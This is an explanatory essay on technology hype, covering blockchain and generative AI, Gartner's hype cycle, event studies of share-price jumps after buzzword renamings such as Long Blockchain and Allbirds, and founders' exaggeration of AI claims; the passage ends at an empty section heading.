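# Technology hype cycles from blockchain to AI: how buzzwords spread through startups and what happened to earlier waves

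## The blockchain boom, the AI boom and the hype cycle

A buzzword is a technical term that people use, often loosely, mainly to win attention, money or status. In the late 2010s the leading buzzword in business was "blockchain", a kind of shared digital ledger. Startups, banks, food companies and recruiters applied the word to almost any activity that involved keeping records. Since late 2022 "AI" (artificial intelligence) has spread in the same way, and further. Both words name real technologies, but both also attracted hype, meaning public expectations that ran ahead of what the technology had demonstrated. The best-known picture of how hype rises and falls is the hype cycle, a curve that the research firm Gartner redraws every year.

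### How a blockchain works

The idea of a blockchain began with digital cash. A coin that exists only as data is easy to copy, so its owner can pay two people with the same coin. Ordinarily, a bank or mint prevents this "double-spending" by checking every payment. In October 2008 an author who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto and has never come forward proposed a way to do without one. *Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008) starts from the point that a payee can be sure a coin is unspent only by knowing about every transaction. All payments therefore have to be public, and everyone has to agree on their order.

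Bitcoin users broadcast their payments to all participating computers. Each computer gathers recent payments into a block and adds the hash of the previous block. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from any data, and it changes completely if a single character of the data changes. If someone altered an old payment, its block's hash would no longer match the one recorded in the next block, and others could see the mismatch.

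The computers on the network must also agree on which version of the record counts. Before a computer may add its block, it has to find a number that, when run through the formula with the block, gives a hash below a set threshold. It can find one only by trial and error. Vitalik Buterin's *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014), the founding document of a later blockchain, put the average at about 2^69 attempts per block, or roughly 600 billion billion. This search, known as proof-of-work, takes a great deal of computation, but the result is easy to check, and whoever succeeds earns new coins. When two versions of the record compete, everyone follows the one with the most work behind it.

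To rewrite a payment, an attacker has to redo its block and all later ones and then overtake everybody else. Say the attacker controls a share q of the computing power and the honest participants control p = 1 − q. If q is smaller than p, the chance of ever making up a gap of z blocks is (q/p)^z, which shrinks exponentially as blocks pile up. If the attacker has half the power, no wait is long enough to make the payment safe. Nakamoto then allowed for the head start an attacker could build in secret, and calculated how long a payee must wait to push the risk below 0.1%. At Bitcoin's pace of about one block every ten minutes, the wait is five blocks (50 minutes) against an attacker with 10% of the power, 24 blocks (four hours) against one with 30%, and 340 blocks (more than two days) against one with 45%.

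The design lets parties who do not trust one another reach agreement without a referee. This is narrower than the slogans of the time suggested. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide for the US standards agency NIST, notes that users must still trust the cryptography, the programmers, and the assumption that no majority is secretly colluding. It also cites an estimate that Bitcoin used about as much electricity as Ireland. No blockchain can check whether what people enter is true. If a seller falsely records that a parcel has left the warehouse, the ledger will preserve that entry just as it would a correct one.

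The word "blockchain" covered both "permissionless" networks like Bitcoin, which anyone can join, and the "permissioned" kind that companies often preferred, in which an owner or a consortium decides who may read and write. Permissioned networks can usually skip Bitcoin's computation-heavy search because the members know each other. But as Yaga and colleagues point out, the owner can also legitimately replace blocks. A permissioned ledger among firms that already have contracts with one another comes close to an ordinary shared database with a good change history.

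A token is a tradable digital unit whose ownership a blockchain records. It may stand for a dollar, a company share or nothing at all. Buterin's *Ethereum Whitepaper* describes a token system as "a database with one operation", which takes X units from A and gives them to B if A has them and approves. Its core is four lines of code, so anyone able to copy a few lines could issue a token and sell it to the public. This way of raising money became known as an initial coin offering (ICO).

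A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and run by the network's computers, which record the results. One of Buterin's examples is crop insurance. A farmer in Iowa buys a contract that reads a weather feed and pays out automatically in a drought. The contract can act only on the data it receives, so both sides have to trust whoever runs the weather feed. Most business uses of smart contracts have the same limitation.

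### What generative AI does

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Until about 2020, most commercial machine learning systems classified things or made predictions. For example, a system might estimate the probability that a card payment was fraudulent, or label a photograph. Each system did one job, and a company that wanted one usually needed its own data and specialists.

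Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content on request. The large language models behind chatbots learn by predicting the next fragment of text across a very large amount of writing, and developers then train them further to follow instructions. One model can summarise a contract, translate a letter or repair a program, and the user switches between these jobs by asking in plain language. The drawback is that an answer can read well and be wrong. More recently, vendors have started selling AI agents, which Gartner (2025) defines as software that perceives, decides and acts towards a goal with full or partial autonomy.

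Even specialists use the term "generative AI" loosely. Arun Chandrasekaran, a Gartner analyst, told VentureBeat (2023) that it covers many technologies, from the underlying models to tools for writing prompts. "AI" is broader still because it includes older kinds of machine learning. A bank that has used machine learning to score payments for fraud since 2010 can truthfully say it uses AI.

Claims about AI are easier for outsiders to check than most claims about blockchain were. Anyone could type a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, the week it came out and judge the reply, whereas a customer of a firm that had moved its records to a blockchain would have noticed no difference. However, a good reply to one person's question is weak evidence that a company saves money by using the product.

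### Two timelines

The price of bitcoin, the first and largest cryptocurrency, served the press as a gauge for the whole blockchain field.

- October 2008 to January 2009: Nakamoto published the design and then started the network.
- 2014: Buterin's whitepaper appeared, at a time when attention was moving from the coin to the ledger underneath it and to the programs that might run there.
- December 2017: bitcoin reached nearly $20,000, at the end of a year in which ICOs had boomed.
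- 2018: the price fell by more than 80%, to a little over $3,000 in December. In October Yaga and colleagues had predicted that the hype would die down and that blockchain would become just another tool.
- September and October 2019: Gartner reported in September 2019 that 60% of chief information officers expected some adoption of blockchain within three years. A month later another release from Gartner had the technology sliding into disillusionment, with most company projects stuck in experimentation.
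- 2020 to November 2021: prices rose a second time, to about $69,000 for bitcoin. Much of the new activity was in lending and trading through smart contracts and in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which stand for unique items such as a piece of digital art.
- 2022: bitcoin fell to about $16,000 by November, the month in which FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, went bankrupt.

Bitcoin first passed its 2021 high in March 2024, but token prices have often diverged from ordinary businesses' use of blockchains.

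The AI boom began almost as the second blockchain boom ended. ChatGPT came out 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

- Late summer 2022: the phrase was spreading before the product. The Fortune reporter Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, recalled that pitches about "generative AI" began to clutter her inbox that summer. The term had already appeared in a Gartner report in 2020.
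- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- August 2023: Gartner put generative AI at the peak of its 2023 curve for emerging technologies and projected "transformational benefit" within two to five years.
- 2025: generative AI was on its way down the curve, as the Financial Times, in *Generative AI's rapid journey through the 'hype cycle'*, noted three years after ChatGPT's launch. AI agents had taken its place at the top.
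- May 2026: the reporter Hwang relayed Gartner's finding that none of 30 technologies on its 2026 generative AI curve had reached the final phase, that of settled productive use.
- October 2026: Gartner (2026) found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expected to within two years. It also forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of projects with such agents by the end of 2027.

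In early December 2026, the AI boom was four years old and had not yet had a downturn like blockchain's in 2018. In October, Gartner still described AI investment as strong, but the value companies got from it as uneven.

In a 2019 survey, about three in five respondents expected to adopt blockchain soon, and in a 2026 survey about the same share expected to adopt AI agents. Respondents can easily state an intention without acting on it, so these figures are poor evidence for either technology. The 17% who have already deployed agents are better evidence, and so is Gartner's 2019 remark that most blockchain projects were still experiments.

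### The hype cycle, phase by phase

In 1995, Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle, a curve that plots a technology's visibility against its maturity. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes the signs of each of the curve's five phases, whose names have barely changed since.

- Innovation trigger: a breakthrough, a demonstration or even a press release attracts publicity. Usually there is no usable product yet.
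- Peak of inflated expectations: the press speculates, and many small vendors and startups enter the market and use the hype in their marketing. A few bold companies run trials, while most look into the technology and do nothing. Early investors may want to sell.
- Trough of disillusionment: some trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and vendors merge or close. The survivors improve their products. Fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted the technology.
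- Slope of enlightenment: companies learn from experience where the technology helps and where it does not, and second- and third-generation products appear.
- Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption takes off, typically once about 30% of the intended users have the technology or are acquiring it.

Linden and Fenn estimate that an ordinary technology takes five to eight years to pass through the hype cycle, and that a slow one takes one or two decades.

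Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. Linden and Fenn wrote that for the first half of the curve, the analysts rely more on the level of hype than on maturity. "At the peak" therefore means that many people are talking about a technology, and is little evidence of whether it works. The model also allows for many exceptions. Some technologies reach wide use without passing through the peak and the trough. "Ghosts" work but find too few buyers, others go extinct before the plateau, and "phoenixes" cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. With that many exceptions, almost any history fits the model in hindsight, which is a reason to check the curve against earlier waves before using it to forecast.

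*Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reported that machine learning had reached the top of that year's hype cycle and that blockchain was rapidly approaching it. The same article lists machine learning among the technologies whose hype was starting to fade, so it had probably just passed the peak. In 2019 blockchain was heading into the trough, and by 2023 AI was back at the peak as generative AI. Linden and Fenn had classed artificial intelligence as a "phoenix" in 2003, along with "intelligent agents". Neither history looks much like a single rise, a single fall and a steady climb.

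### Four tests for both booms

Gartner's curve tracks attention, which alone cannot show whether people went on to use a technology or only talked about it. Four simpler questions can show this, if asked in the same way about both booms.

If investors paid more for a company, or funded it more readily, after it adopted a buzzword, then the word was worth something to the company whether or not it had a product to match. New jobs are a better sign of commitment than announcements because salaries cost more than press releases, although employers can also post vacancies for show. Pilots, which are limited trials inside an organisation, do not by themselves show that a technology has come into ordinary use. Large companies start them for many reasons, including the wish to be seen trying, and the number of pilots can rise for years while nobody's daily work changes.

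A technology has produced a lasting product if that product is still in ordinary use, not on trial, after the peak of attention has passed. A high token price is not enough by itself, since people can trade a token that nobody uses for anything else. Linden and Fenn observed that some technologies disappear as a category because other products absorb them. Tracking the old buzzword instead of the product would wrongly suggest that these technologies had failed.

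Enough time has passed to apply all four tests to blockchain. For AI, the last test depends on when attention peaked. If attention to generative AI peaked around 2023, as Gartner's curves imply, the products that people still use every day in late 2026 already count as lasting. If AI as a whole is still to peak, none of them can count yet, and the closest substitute for the test is how widely people use them in everyday life now.

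## Company renaming and its effect on share prices

A company can adopt a buzzword simply by adding it to its name. If its shares trade on an exchange, investors' reaction shows in the price within hours. In December 2017, with bitcoin near its peak, the small American drinks maker Long Island Iced Tea Corp. became Long Blockchain Corp. and said it was shifting its main business from tea to blockchain technology. *Name changes as a bubble symptom*, by the fund manager Owen Lamont, puts the rise in its shares at almost 300%. Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching* reports a rise of more than 400% on the day, and says the company was facing removal from the Nasdaq exchange and had not yet found a blockchain partner. The FBI later investigated the episode.

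A single jump like this is weak evidence that the name change caused it. Bitcoin was in the headlines that week, the shares of very small companies often swing for no apparent reason, and people tend to forget the companies that changed their names and saw nothing happen. Economists address these problems with event studies, which compare many renamed companies with a control.

### How an event study works

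1. Find the day on which investors first learned of the new name. This is the event day, or day 0.
2. Choose a window of days around it. The window often opens a few days early, in case the news leaked, and closes some days or months later.
3. Choose a control, which stands for what the share would have done without the news. It may be an index of the whole exchange or a company of similar size in the same industry.
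4. On each day, subtract the control's return from the company's return. The difference is the abnormal return.
5. Add up the abnormal returns over the window to get the cumulative abnormal return (CAR), then average the CARs of all the companies.

In symbols, if R(i,t) is the return of company i on day t and R(c,t) is the return of its control, then

AR(i,t) = R(i,t) − R(c,t)

CAR(i) = the sum of AR(i,t) over every day t in the window

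Suppose a company renames itself on day 0 and the window runs from the day before to two days after.

| Day | Company's return | Control's return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +5% | +1% | +4% |
| 0 | +50% | +2% | +48% |
| +1 | +10% | 0% | +10% |
| +2 | −5% | −1% | −4% |

The CAR is 4 + 48 + 10 − 4 = 58%. If the study contained only one other company, with a CAR of 2%, the average would be 30%, which is far from either company's CAR. It therefore helps to know how many companies gained as well as the average gain.

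Adding daily percentages gives only an approximate total, because each day's return builds on the previous day's price. An investor who held the example shares throughout would have made about 65%, compared with 2% on the control. The difference, 63 percentage points, is the buy-and-hold abnormal return, which some researchers prefer. The two measures are close over a few days but can differ a lot over several months, especially for shares with volatile prices.

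A price change after a renaming has to be compared with the ordinary noise in returns. If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of s, their sum over T days has a standard deviation of about s × √T, and averaging over N independent companies divides that by √N. *The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2020) covers 31 blockchain or cryptocurrency renamings, in which daily returns had a standard deviation of about 5.2%. The typical error in the average is then about 1% for a single day but 12% for a window of 180 days. The true error is larger because these companies also tended to rise and fall together with bitcoin. A study of this size can easily detect a 30% jump on the first day, but it cannot show whether a 10% gain or loss half a year later is real.

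### Companies that added and dropped ".com"

Most company renamings have little effect on the share price. Akyildirim and colleagues cite Bosch and Hirschey (1989) and Karpoff and Rankine (1994), who found only weak reactions to corporate name changes, with results that depended on the choice of sample. Reactions during the internet boom were very different.

In *A Rose.com by any other name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies, chosen from an initial list of 147, that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' average cumulative abnormal return was about 74% over the ten days around the name-change announcement. Lamont points out that almost all of them traded over the counter, through dealers and not on a major exchange, so the result mostly concerns small and thinly traded shares.

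The three economists then sorted the companies into four classes by how much internet business each actually did, from firms that did nothing else to firms whose main business was unrelated to it. The gains were about the same in all four classes, though they should have differed if buyers were responding to a company's prospects on the internet. Rau, in *Name Changes*, a summary of his own research, concludes that a mere association with the internet seemed to be enough to produce the gains.

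Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau also found no decline after the jump and described the gain as permanent. But their last renamings took place in 1999, and internet shares crashed in 2000, so "permanent" can mean only that the gain lasted a few more months in a rising market.

After the crash, few companies added ".com" and many took it off. *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn* (Cooper, Khorana and colleagues, 2005) found that investors rewarded these deletions too, with an average cumulative abnormal return of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. It is hard to see how both adding the suffix in 1999 and removing it after 2000 could have been good news about a company's business. Companies dropping the suffix may also have been abandoning loss-making websites, which would be real news. But the simplest explanation is that investors liked the word in 1999 and disliked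 it after the crash, and managers renamed their companies to suit.

### Blockchain names and blockchain announcements

Akyildirim and colleagues collected 82 company renamings in 13 countries between December 2015 and June 2019. They classified 31 as blockchain or cryptocurrency renamings and used the 51 unrelated ones as a comparison group. Of the 31, two came before 2017 and 23 in 2017 and 2018. A seller of women's fitness clothing became The Crypto Company, and a tea producer, Ping Shan Famous Tea, became Blockchain Group. In most cases the researchers could find no change in the company beyond its name.

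One day after the announcement, companies that took blockchain-related names had an average abnormal return of 32%, compared with 5.5% for ordinary renamings. The average for the blockchain group was 53% in 2017, and it was higher in the United States (40%) than in Germany (9%). These companies' profits and debt-to-equity ratios then fell relative to what their other characteristics would predict. Their shares also began to move more closely with the cryptocurrency market, so investors who thought they were buying an ordinary business with a new plan were also exposed to cryptocurrency prices.

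The sample has two weaknesses. The researchers left out companies worth less than $50 million, but they appear to have measured size during the study period. If so, a tiny company could have been included because its shares soared, while a similar one whose shares stayed flat was left out, which would inflate the average. The 31 cases also count Fortress Blockchain twice, once for adopting that name in 2018 and once for changing it to Fortress Technologies in 2019, so at least one of the "blockchain renamings" removed the word.

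Jain and Jain (2019), in *Blockchain hysteria*, looked more narrowly at companies that added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names. They too found significant positive abnormal returns, and concluded that the companies had renamed themselves to exploit excitement about bitcoin's price.

A company can also associate itself with a technology without changing its name. In January 2018, the photography company Eastman Kodak announced that it was entering the cryptocurrency market, and its shares rose from $3.10 to $12.75 in less than a day.

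Stephanie Cheng and three co-authors searched the 8-K forms on which American listed companies must promptly report important events (summarised in *Riding the Mania of Blockchain*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). They found 736 forms from 224 companies that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency between January 2009 and June 2018, and had usable data for 82 of the companies. They read each company's first such form and classed the company as "existing" if it showed real commitment or a track record in the technology, and "speculative" if it did not. Speculative companies tended to mention blockchain vaguely, for example while announcing a new board member. The number of first announcements followed the price of bitcoin with a short lag, and 77% of the companies behind the surge after January 2017 were speculative. Speculative companies' shares rose strongly on the news, while those of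 existing companies hardly moved.

*I am a blockchain too* (Daniel Cahill and colleagues, 2020) used a much larger sample of 713 blockchain announcements by companies around the world. The average abnormal return was about 5% on the day of the announcement. It was higher for small companies, American companies, speculative announcements, and announcements made in late 2017 and early 2018. The 32% return for renamings came from a small group of companies that had gone as far as changing their identity, so the 5% is a better guide to the typical blockchain announcement.

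Autore, Clarke and Jiang (2021), in *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?*, found that the initial share-price reaction to companies' investments in blockchain technology averaged close to 13%. Credible investments, meaning those that were already at an advanced stage or that later appeared in the company's financial statements, produced a larger initial jump and little or no reversal.

Autore and colleagues' finding that credible blockchain investments brought lasting gains conflicts with the other two studies. Cahill and colleagues found that speculative announcements earned higher returns, and Cheng and colleagues found almost no reaction to companies with a real commitment. Timing may explain part of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues suggest that investors often knew about serious projects before the 8-K appeared, so the price had already risen, whereas Autore and colleagues tried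 to date the first public news of each investment. The studies also classified investments differently. Autore and colleagues relied partly on later financial statements, which investors could not have read on the day of the announcement. Companies whose shares held up may also have found it easier to fund and report on their projects, so the lasting gains may have helped make the investments credible, rather than the reverse. The result from Autore and colleagues is still the best evidence that some of the blockchain gains had a real basis.

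### How long the gains lasted

| Study | What the companies did | First gain | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau | took an internet name | 74% over ten days | no decline in the period studied |
| Cheng and colleagues | filed a speculative first 8-K on blockchain | strong | mostly gone within 30 days |
| Jain and Jain | added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to the name | significant | positive for two months, negative five months after |
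| Autore and colleagues | invested in blockchain | about 13% | reversal over three months, except for credible investments |
| Akyildirim and colleagues | took a blockchain or cryptocurrency name | 32% after one day | gone after a quarter on one test, a small remainder at six months on another |

Akyildirim and colleagues say in one part of their paper that the premium lasted up to six months and in another that it vanished after a quarter. The six-month claim depends on figures that are hard to interpret. They report average returns of 32% after one day, 8.8% after five, 4.6% after ten and 0.8% after 180. They call these returns cumulative, in which case most of the gain disappeared within a week. But the ten-day figure is about half the five-day figure, as it would be if both were daily averages of a similar total gain. If they are daily averages, the total gain was 44% after five days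 and 46% after ten, and the shares had not fallen back by then. The one-day figure is the same on either reading, so it is the safest to use.

Their other test avoids the problem. For each company, they estimated whether daily returns were higher than usual after the renaming, allowing for movements in the local market. Returns were higher in the first five days for 25 of the 31 blockchain renamings, and the difference was statistically significant for 11. It was significant for only four over the first sixty days, and for none over the whole period after the change. This fits Jain and Jain's finding of a gain that faded within months.

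CXO Advisory, a website that summarizes financial research, describes what is probably an earlier version of the study by Autore and colleagues. That version covered 207 stocks on the two main American exchanges from October 2008 to March 2018, and followed them from five days before the announcement to 65 trading days after it. It found an initial gain of 15% followed by a reversal of 10%. The study compared the shares with five controls, including technology funds, financial funds and portfolios of similar companies. Using several controls is sensible because the choice can change the result. For example, a blockchain company that falls by 20% while its sector falls by 25% and the market stays flat has outperformed its sector but underperformed the market.

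Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the price of bitcoin. A company that renamed itself in September 2017 did so before three months of rising cryptocurrency prices, while one that renamed itself in late December did so just before the crash. How long the gain appears to last therefore depends on how many companies of each kind are in the sample. Investors also keep seeing a new name in lists of shares long after they have forgotten an 8-K, which may be why the gains from renaming seem to have lasted longer than those from speculative filings. But each study covers only a few dozen volatile companies, so a difference between one month and three doesn't support strong conclusions.

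The dotcom result is the outlier, and it does not prove that a fashionable name creates lasting value. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau stopped collecting data before the crash, and soon afterwards investors were bidding up the shares of companies that dropped the suffix.

### AI names and the case of Allbirds

In April 2026 Lamont counted 33 companies on the major American exchanges that had taken AI-related names since the start of 2023. Four did so in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in the first months of 2026. Several of the old names had followed earlier trends. The NFT Gaming Company became Gaxos.ai, Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI, and BIT Mining became SOLAI.

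As far as Lamont knows, most of these renamings did not produce a spectacular rise in the shares. This is an informal observation, with no control group or average return, and a rise of 5% or 10% would not have stood out. An event study might well find some effect, but if AI names had routinely brought gains like the 53% of 2017, somebody watching these shares would probably have noticed.

In April 2026, shares in Myseum, a company with annual revenue of $550 (not thousands or millions), rose 129% after it announced that it would become Myseum.AI. Allbirds, a maker of wool sneakers that had gone public in 2021 at a value of $4.1 billion, rose even more that month. According to Bloomberg's *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It* (2026), it was days away from closing down when it announced on 15 April that it would move into AI computing infrastructure. It planned to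 sell its shoe business for $39 million, rename itself NewBird AI, and rent out the specialised chips on which AI models run. The shares closed 582% higher that day, and the company's market value went from $22 million to $148 million. Intelligize reports a 641% rise, which may be the highest point during the day.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* that most of that gain disappeared within weeks. On 17 June the company changed its name again, to Smartbird, and the shares rose more than 50% in the morning before falling back. By then it had doubled its financing to $100 million and hired Nadia Carlsten, who had launched Denmark's first AI supercomputer, as chief executive, but it had no customers and had built no infrastructure.

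In early November Smartbird announced a partnership with the server maker Supermicro, one of only three computing agreements it made during the year, but its shares did not recover. Toon (2026) reports in *Smartbird AI pivot in trouble amid Supermicro China chip scandal* that the shares peaked at nearly $20 in April and that their high for the week was $1.23 on 2 December, a fall of more than 90%. That was not far above the level at which Nasdaq can remove a company. Toon also doubts whether the Supermicro deal can go ahead, because US prosecutors have charged a Supermicro co-founder over alleged attempts to sell AI chips to China.

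Allbirds looks like Long Island Iced Tea in almost every respect an event study would measure. It was a small, failing consumer company that adopted a fashionable technology and saw its shares multiply in a day. But its new managers did raise money and hire someone with relevant experience, and a company can do both and still fail. We can't determine from the share price alone whether the plan was insincere or just unsuccessful.

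### Why the shares rose

If investors learn of a change of business from a renaming, a higher share price may be sensible. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at NYU Stern, distinguishes four reasons for a new name: to escape a bad reputation, reflect a new business model, attract customers, or fool investors. The first three can change a company's future cash flows, and therefore its value, but fooling investors adds no value. On this view, Allbirds could have been worth more after April because a company with a plan is worth more than one about to close.

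Real news about a company's plans does not easily explain such large price jumps. Allbirds gained $126 million in market value on a plan that had about $50 million of financing and no customers. Lamont does not doubt that such companies sincerely mean to change their business, but finds the price changes implausibly large for the amount of new information. The average results also count against the real-news explanation. Companies that took internet names gained about the same whatever their involvement with the internet, and profits fell after blockchain renamings. The credible investments studied by Autore and colleagues are the main exception.

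Lamont prefers the "catering" explanation, from the finance scholars Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler. If investors will pay more for companies with some fashionable characteristic, managers have a reason to acquire it or appear to. The theory predicts that companies will adopt fashionable names in waves as prices rise and drop them when the fashion ends, and they do. Around 1960, companies gave themselves names that sounded like electronics. Lamont quotes Burton Malkiel's account of American Music Guild, which sold records door to door, renamed itself Space-Tone, and had its shares rise from 2 to 14 within a few weeks of their sale to the public.

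Mutual funds offer a cleaner test because the price of a fund share follows the value of what the fund owns, so investors who like a new name show it by putting money in. Rau and his co-authors found that funds tended to rename themselves after whichever investment style had recently done well. In the following year, the renamed funds attracted abnormal inflows of about 30% on average, although their performance had not improved. It is therefore difficult to argue that the new names gave investors news of better prospects.

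Catering explains why managers change company names, but not why investors pay more for the shares afterwards. It also does not require the share price to rise after every name change. Managers of the 33 AI companies may have hoped for a rise and not got one.

Another possible explanation is that tiny companies' share prices constantly jump, and journalists pick out the jumps that coincide with an odd name. This explanation has considerable merit. Allbirds was worth $22 million, so a modest amount of buying could move its price a long way. Almost a fifth of its shares had also been sold short, according to Intelligize. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If the price rises instead, they may have to buy quickly to limit their losses, which pushes it up further. This "short squeeze" may account for part of the 582% rise.

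In the five days after a blockchain renaming, 81% of the companies studied by Akyildirim and colleagues had higher returns than usual, compared with 53% after an ordinary renaming, which is close to the half expected by chance. Small size makes the jumps bigger, but it doesn't explain why most of them were upward, because random swings should roughly cancel out over many companies.

Investors also sometimes buy shares in the wrong company. Lamont's example is Greenland Technologies, a New Jersey maker of industrial machinery with no connection to the territory. Its shares swung in March 2025 and January 2026 on political news about the island. Several companies with "quantum" in their names but no quantum computers rose sharply in late 2024. These companies had announced nothing, so neither a new strategy nor managers catering to investors can explain the price moves. Cahill and colleagues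 suggest that blockchain investors were confused in a subtler way, taking the rising price of bitcoin as a sign that any blockchain project would succeed. They acknowledge that some third factor could have driven both bitcoin and the shares.

Confusion over names does not explain the jump in Allbirds' shares, because the company was already well known for its shoes. Lamont thinks this fame helped by making Allbirds a natural "meme stock", a share that people buy together because it is amusing and widely known. That would explain why its shares jumped when those of most companies that took AI names did not, though it fits Myseum less well.

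The evidence suggests that the typical jump happened mostly because investors paid for the word itself, which managers had added on purpose, and that the jump was larger because the companies were small. How much investors will pay for a word may also depend on what else they can buy. Cheng and colleagues argue that in 2017 many investors wanted exposure to blockchain through ordinary shares, but few listed companies could offer it, so the share prices of those few rose. In contrast, an investor who wanted a share in the AI boom in April 2026 did not need to buy a former shoe company, because they could buy Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which was worth $4.8 trillion and had annual revenue of $216 billion.

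## Why startups overstate their technology, and who checks

Most startups have no listed shares whose price a fashionable name could move, but they need money from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, and a first group of customers. Both have to judge a product that may barely exist, in a field that few of them understand. A founder who exaggerates can therefore do better than an honest one, even one with a better product.

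### When exaggeration pays

Suppose half the vendors of a type of software have a strong product, which saves a customer $100,000, and the other half have a weak one, which saves $20,000. Vendors know which kind they have, but customers can find out only by running a trial. Without one, they pay what they expect the software to be worth.

Suppose half of vendors sell a strong product worth $100,000 to a customer, and half sell a weak one worth $20,000. If they all claim to have a strong product, customers pay the average, $60,000. A weak vendor who told the truth would get $20,000, so it gains $40,000 by exaggerating. A strong vendor that talked mainly about its product's errors and limits would sound like an honest weak vendor, and customers would offer it $20,000 too. Customers could test the product in a trial, but if a trial costs $30,000, nobody runs one. It would prevent a $40,000 overpayment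 only half the time, so it is worth $20,000 on average.

If the cost of a trial falls to $15,000, customers start testing, and some weak vendors turn honest because getting caught loses them the sale. The market settles when one weak vendor in three still exaggerates. Customers then pay $80,000 for any product described as strong, but one in four of these is weak, and they overpay for it by $60,000. Their average loss is $15,000, the same as the cost of a trial. If more weak vendors exaggerated, every customer would test and catch them, and if fewer did, customers would stop testing.

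| Cost of a trial | Weak vendors who exaggerate | Price of a product described as strong | Customers who run a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | all | $60,000 | none |
| $15,000 | 1 in 3 | $80,000 | 3 in 4 |
| $5,000 | about 1 in 14 | about $95,000 | about 4 in 5 |

If a share x of weak vendors exaggerates, a trial is worth $80,000 × x/(1 + x)² to the customer. Once trials cost less than $20,000, fewer weak vendors exaggerate, until a trial is worth exactly what it costs.

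Exaggeration becomes rare as checking gets cheaper, but it never disappears, because customers would then stop checking. This holds only if a weak vendor loses something when a customer catches it exaggerating. If it could drop its price to $20,000 and still make the sale, it would have no reason not to exaggerate. Strong vendors also lose when checking is expensive, since they get $60,000 for a product worth $100,000, so they have a reason to pay for proof that customers will believe.

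Unlike these vendors, many real founders do not know how good their product will be, and some believe their own exaggerations.

### Founders who used the hype without believing it

To learn how founders dealt with this pressure, Amy Winecoff and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, both then at Princeton, interviewed 23 people at 20 early-stage American startups for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The startups' products relied on AI, machine learning or predictive analytics. The researchers recruited participants through message boards, Slack groups, cold emails and their own contacts. Seven worked in healthcare, six in business analytics and five in fitness and wellness. Each was asked to define AI, explain why their company used it, and describe their dealings with funders. The study came out a few months before ChatGPT, so it describes the older AI boom, built on systems that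 classify and predict.

Thirteen of the 23 described "AI" as a term with no precise technical meaning that was useful for impressing investors and customers. Several were annoyed by rivals who used the word with little technology to support it, then admitted doing much the same. One said they hated having "AI" in their company's name, but that the company had put it there to benefit from the hype cycle.

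Participants partly blamed investors. One described a junior employee at a venture fund who lies awake imagining that, five years from now, the boss will ask why they passed on the next Lyft. Someone with that fear wants to hear that a startup has AI and may not be able to tell whether it does. When two founders presented the science behind their products, investors dismissed them as "science projects" in one case and "high school projects" in the other.

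Some startups exaggerated through the numbers they reported. One participant said that clients and investors expected an accuracy of at least 90%, and that the company would switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy to get there. Top 3 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right answer is among the model's three best guesses, while top 5 accuracy allows five. The switch raises the score without improving the model, though the new figure is true. Another founder had trained a model on varied data so that it would work on people outside the sample. Its accuracy looked worse than that of competitors who had used tidier, less realistic data, which hurt the company in direct comparisons.

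The same founders described careful data selection and validity checks inside their companies, and in one case an independent evaluation by academics. In *Will Web3 Follow in the Footsteps of the AI Hype Cycle?*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Winecoff wrote that the founders did not believe the hype because they knew the limits of their models. But a company offering "a moon-shaped rock" loses to one promising the moon when the buyer can't tell them apart.

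One participant said that claiming to use AI was much like saying "blockchain", a common way for startups to attract attention with the newest technology. Another called AI a buzzword like crypto and blockchain, and described companies that promise an automated service and then do the work by hand.

A founder who had earlier run a venture-backed company explained why the exaggeration can last for years. Before a startup has revenue, it can sell investors on its promise. Once it has revenue, they can easily measure its growth and ask why it isn't faster. Some founders are therefore tempted to put off earning money and raise another round on a bigger promise.

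Not everyone found the AI label useful. Companies selling to technical customers rarely mentioned AI. One participant warned that a company with ".ai" in its name loses credibility quickly if its predictions are poor, and another said that scientific references on the website brought in the right early users. Approval from the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, seemed to give strong vendors the proof they need. One founder said customers responded to it much better than to statistics. But most of the founders who discussed the approval process found it too expensive or too arbitrary.

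The sample is small, and Winecoff and Watkins do not claim that it represents AI startups in general. They interviewed no investors. The participants had an obvious reason to describe themselves as careful scientists and their competitors as impostors. They were sure that the AI label helped, but could rarely give a concrete example of how. The interviews are good evidence that founders believe exaggeration helps startups raise money, but funding data would be needed to show whether it does.

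### Startups with the AI label and no AI

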